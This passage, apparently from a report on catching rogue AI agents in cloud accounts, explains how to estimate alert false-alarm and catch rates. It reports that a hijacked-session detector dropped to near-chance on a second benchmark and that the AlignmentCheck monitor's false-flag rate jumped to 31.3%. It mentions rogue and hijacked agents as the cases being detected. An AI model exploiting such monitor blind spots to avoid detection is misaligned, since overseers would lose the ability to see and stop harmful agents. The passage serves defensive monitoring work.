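A cloud company can estimate its false-alarm rate fairly well from the share of accounts it flags, because almost every alert is false if rogue accounts are extremely rare. Staff can roughly check that assumption by reviewing a sample of alerts. If they read 100 of 1,000 launch alerts and find no real case, as many as 30 of the 1,000 could plausibly still be real.

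The share of rogue accounts that an alert misses is much harder to measure, because confirmed cases are scarce. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face help a little, but they came from a few companies' tests and left unusual records. Even if an alert had caught nine of ten confirmed cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Random checks are unlikely to find the missed cases. In the invented example, one rogue account is among the roughly 999,000 that the launch alert doesn't flag. Checking 1,000 of those at random would find it about one time in a thousand. Companies are more likely to learn of missed cases from a complaint, another company's records or an agent's log.

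A company can check well whether an alert fires when it should by staging cases with its own test agents in accounts it controls, but the measured catch rate may not hold for real agents. Abbasi and colleagues trained a text-based detector on one benchmark, where it ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones 99.9% of the time. On a second benchmark it did so only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, because it had learned how the first benchmark's data was generated.

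False-alarm rates can change just as much. The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in the other, which included hard negatives. A company that buys a detector should therefore run it on its own traffic for a while, with blocking turned off, before choosing a threshold.
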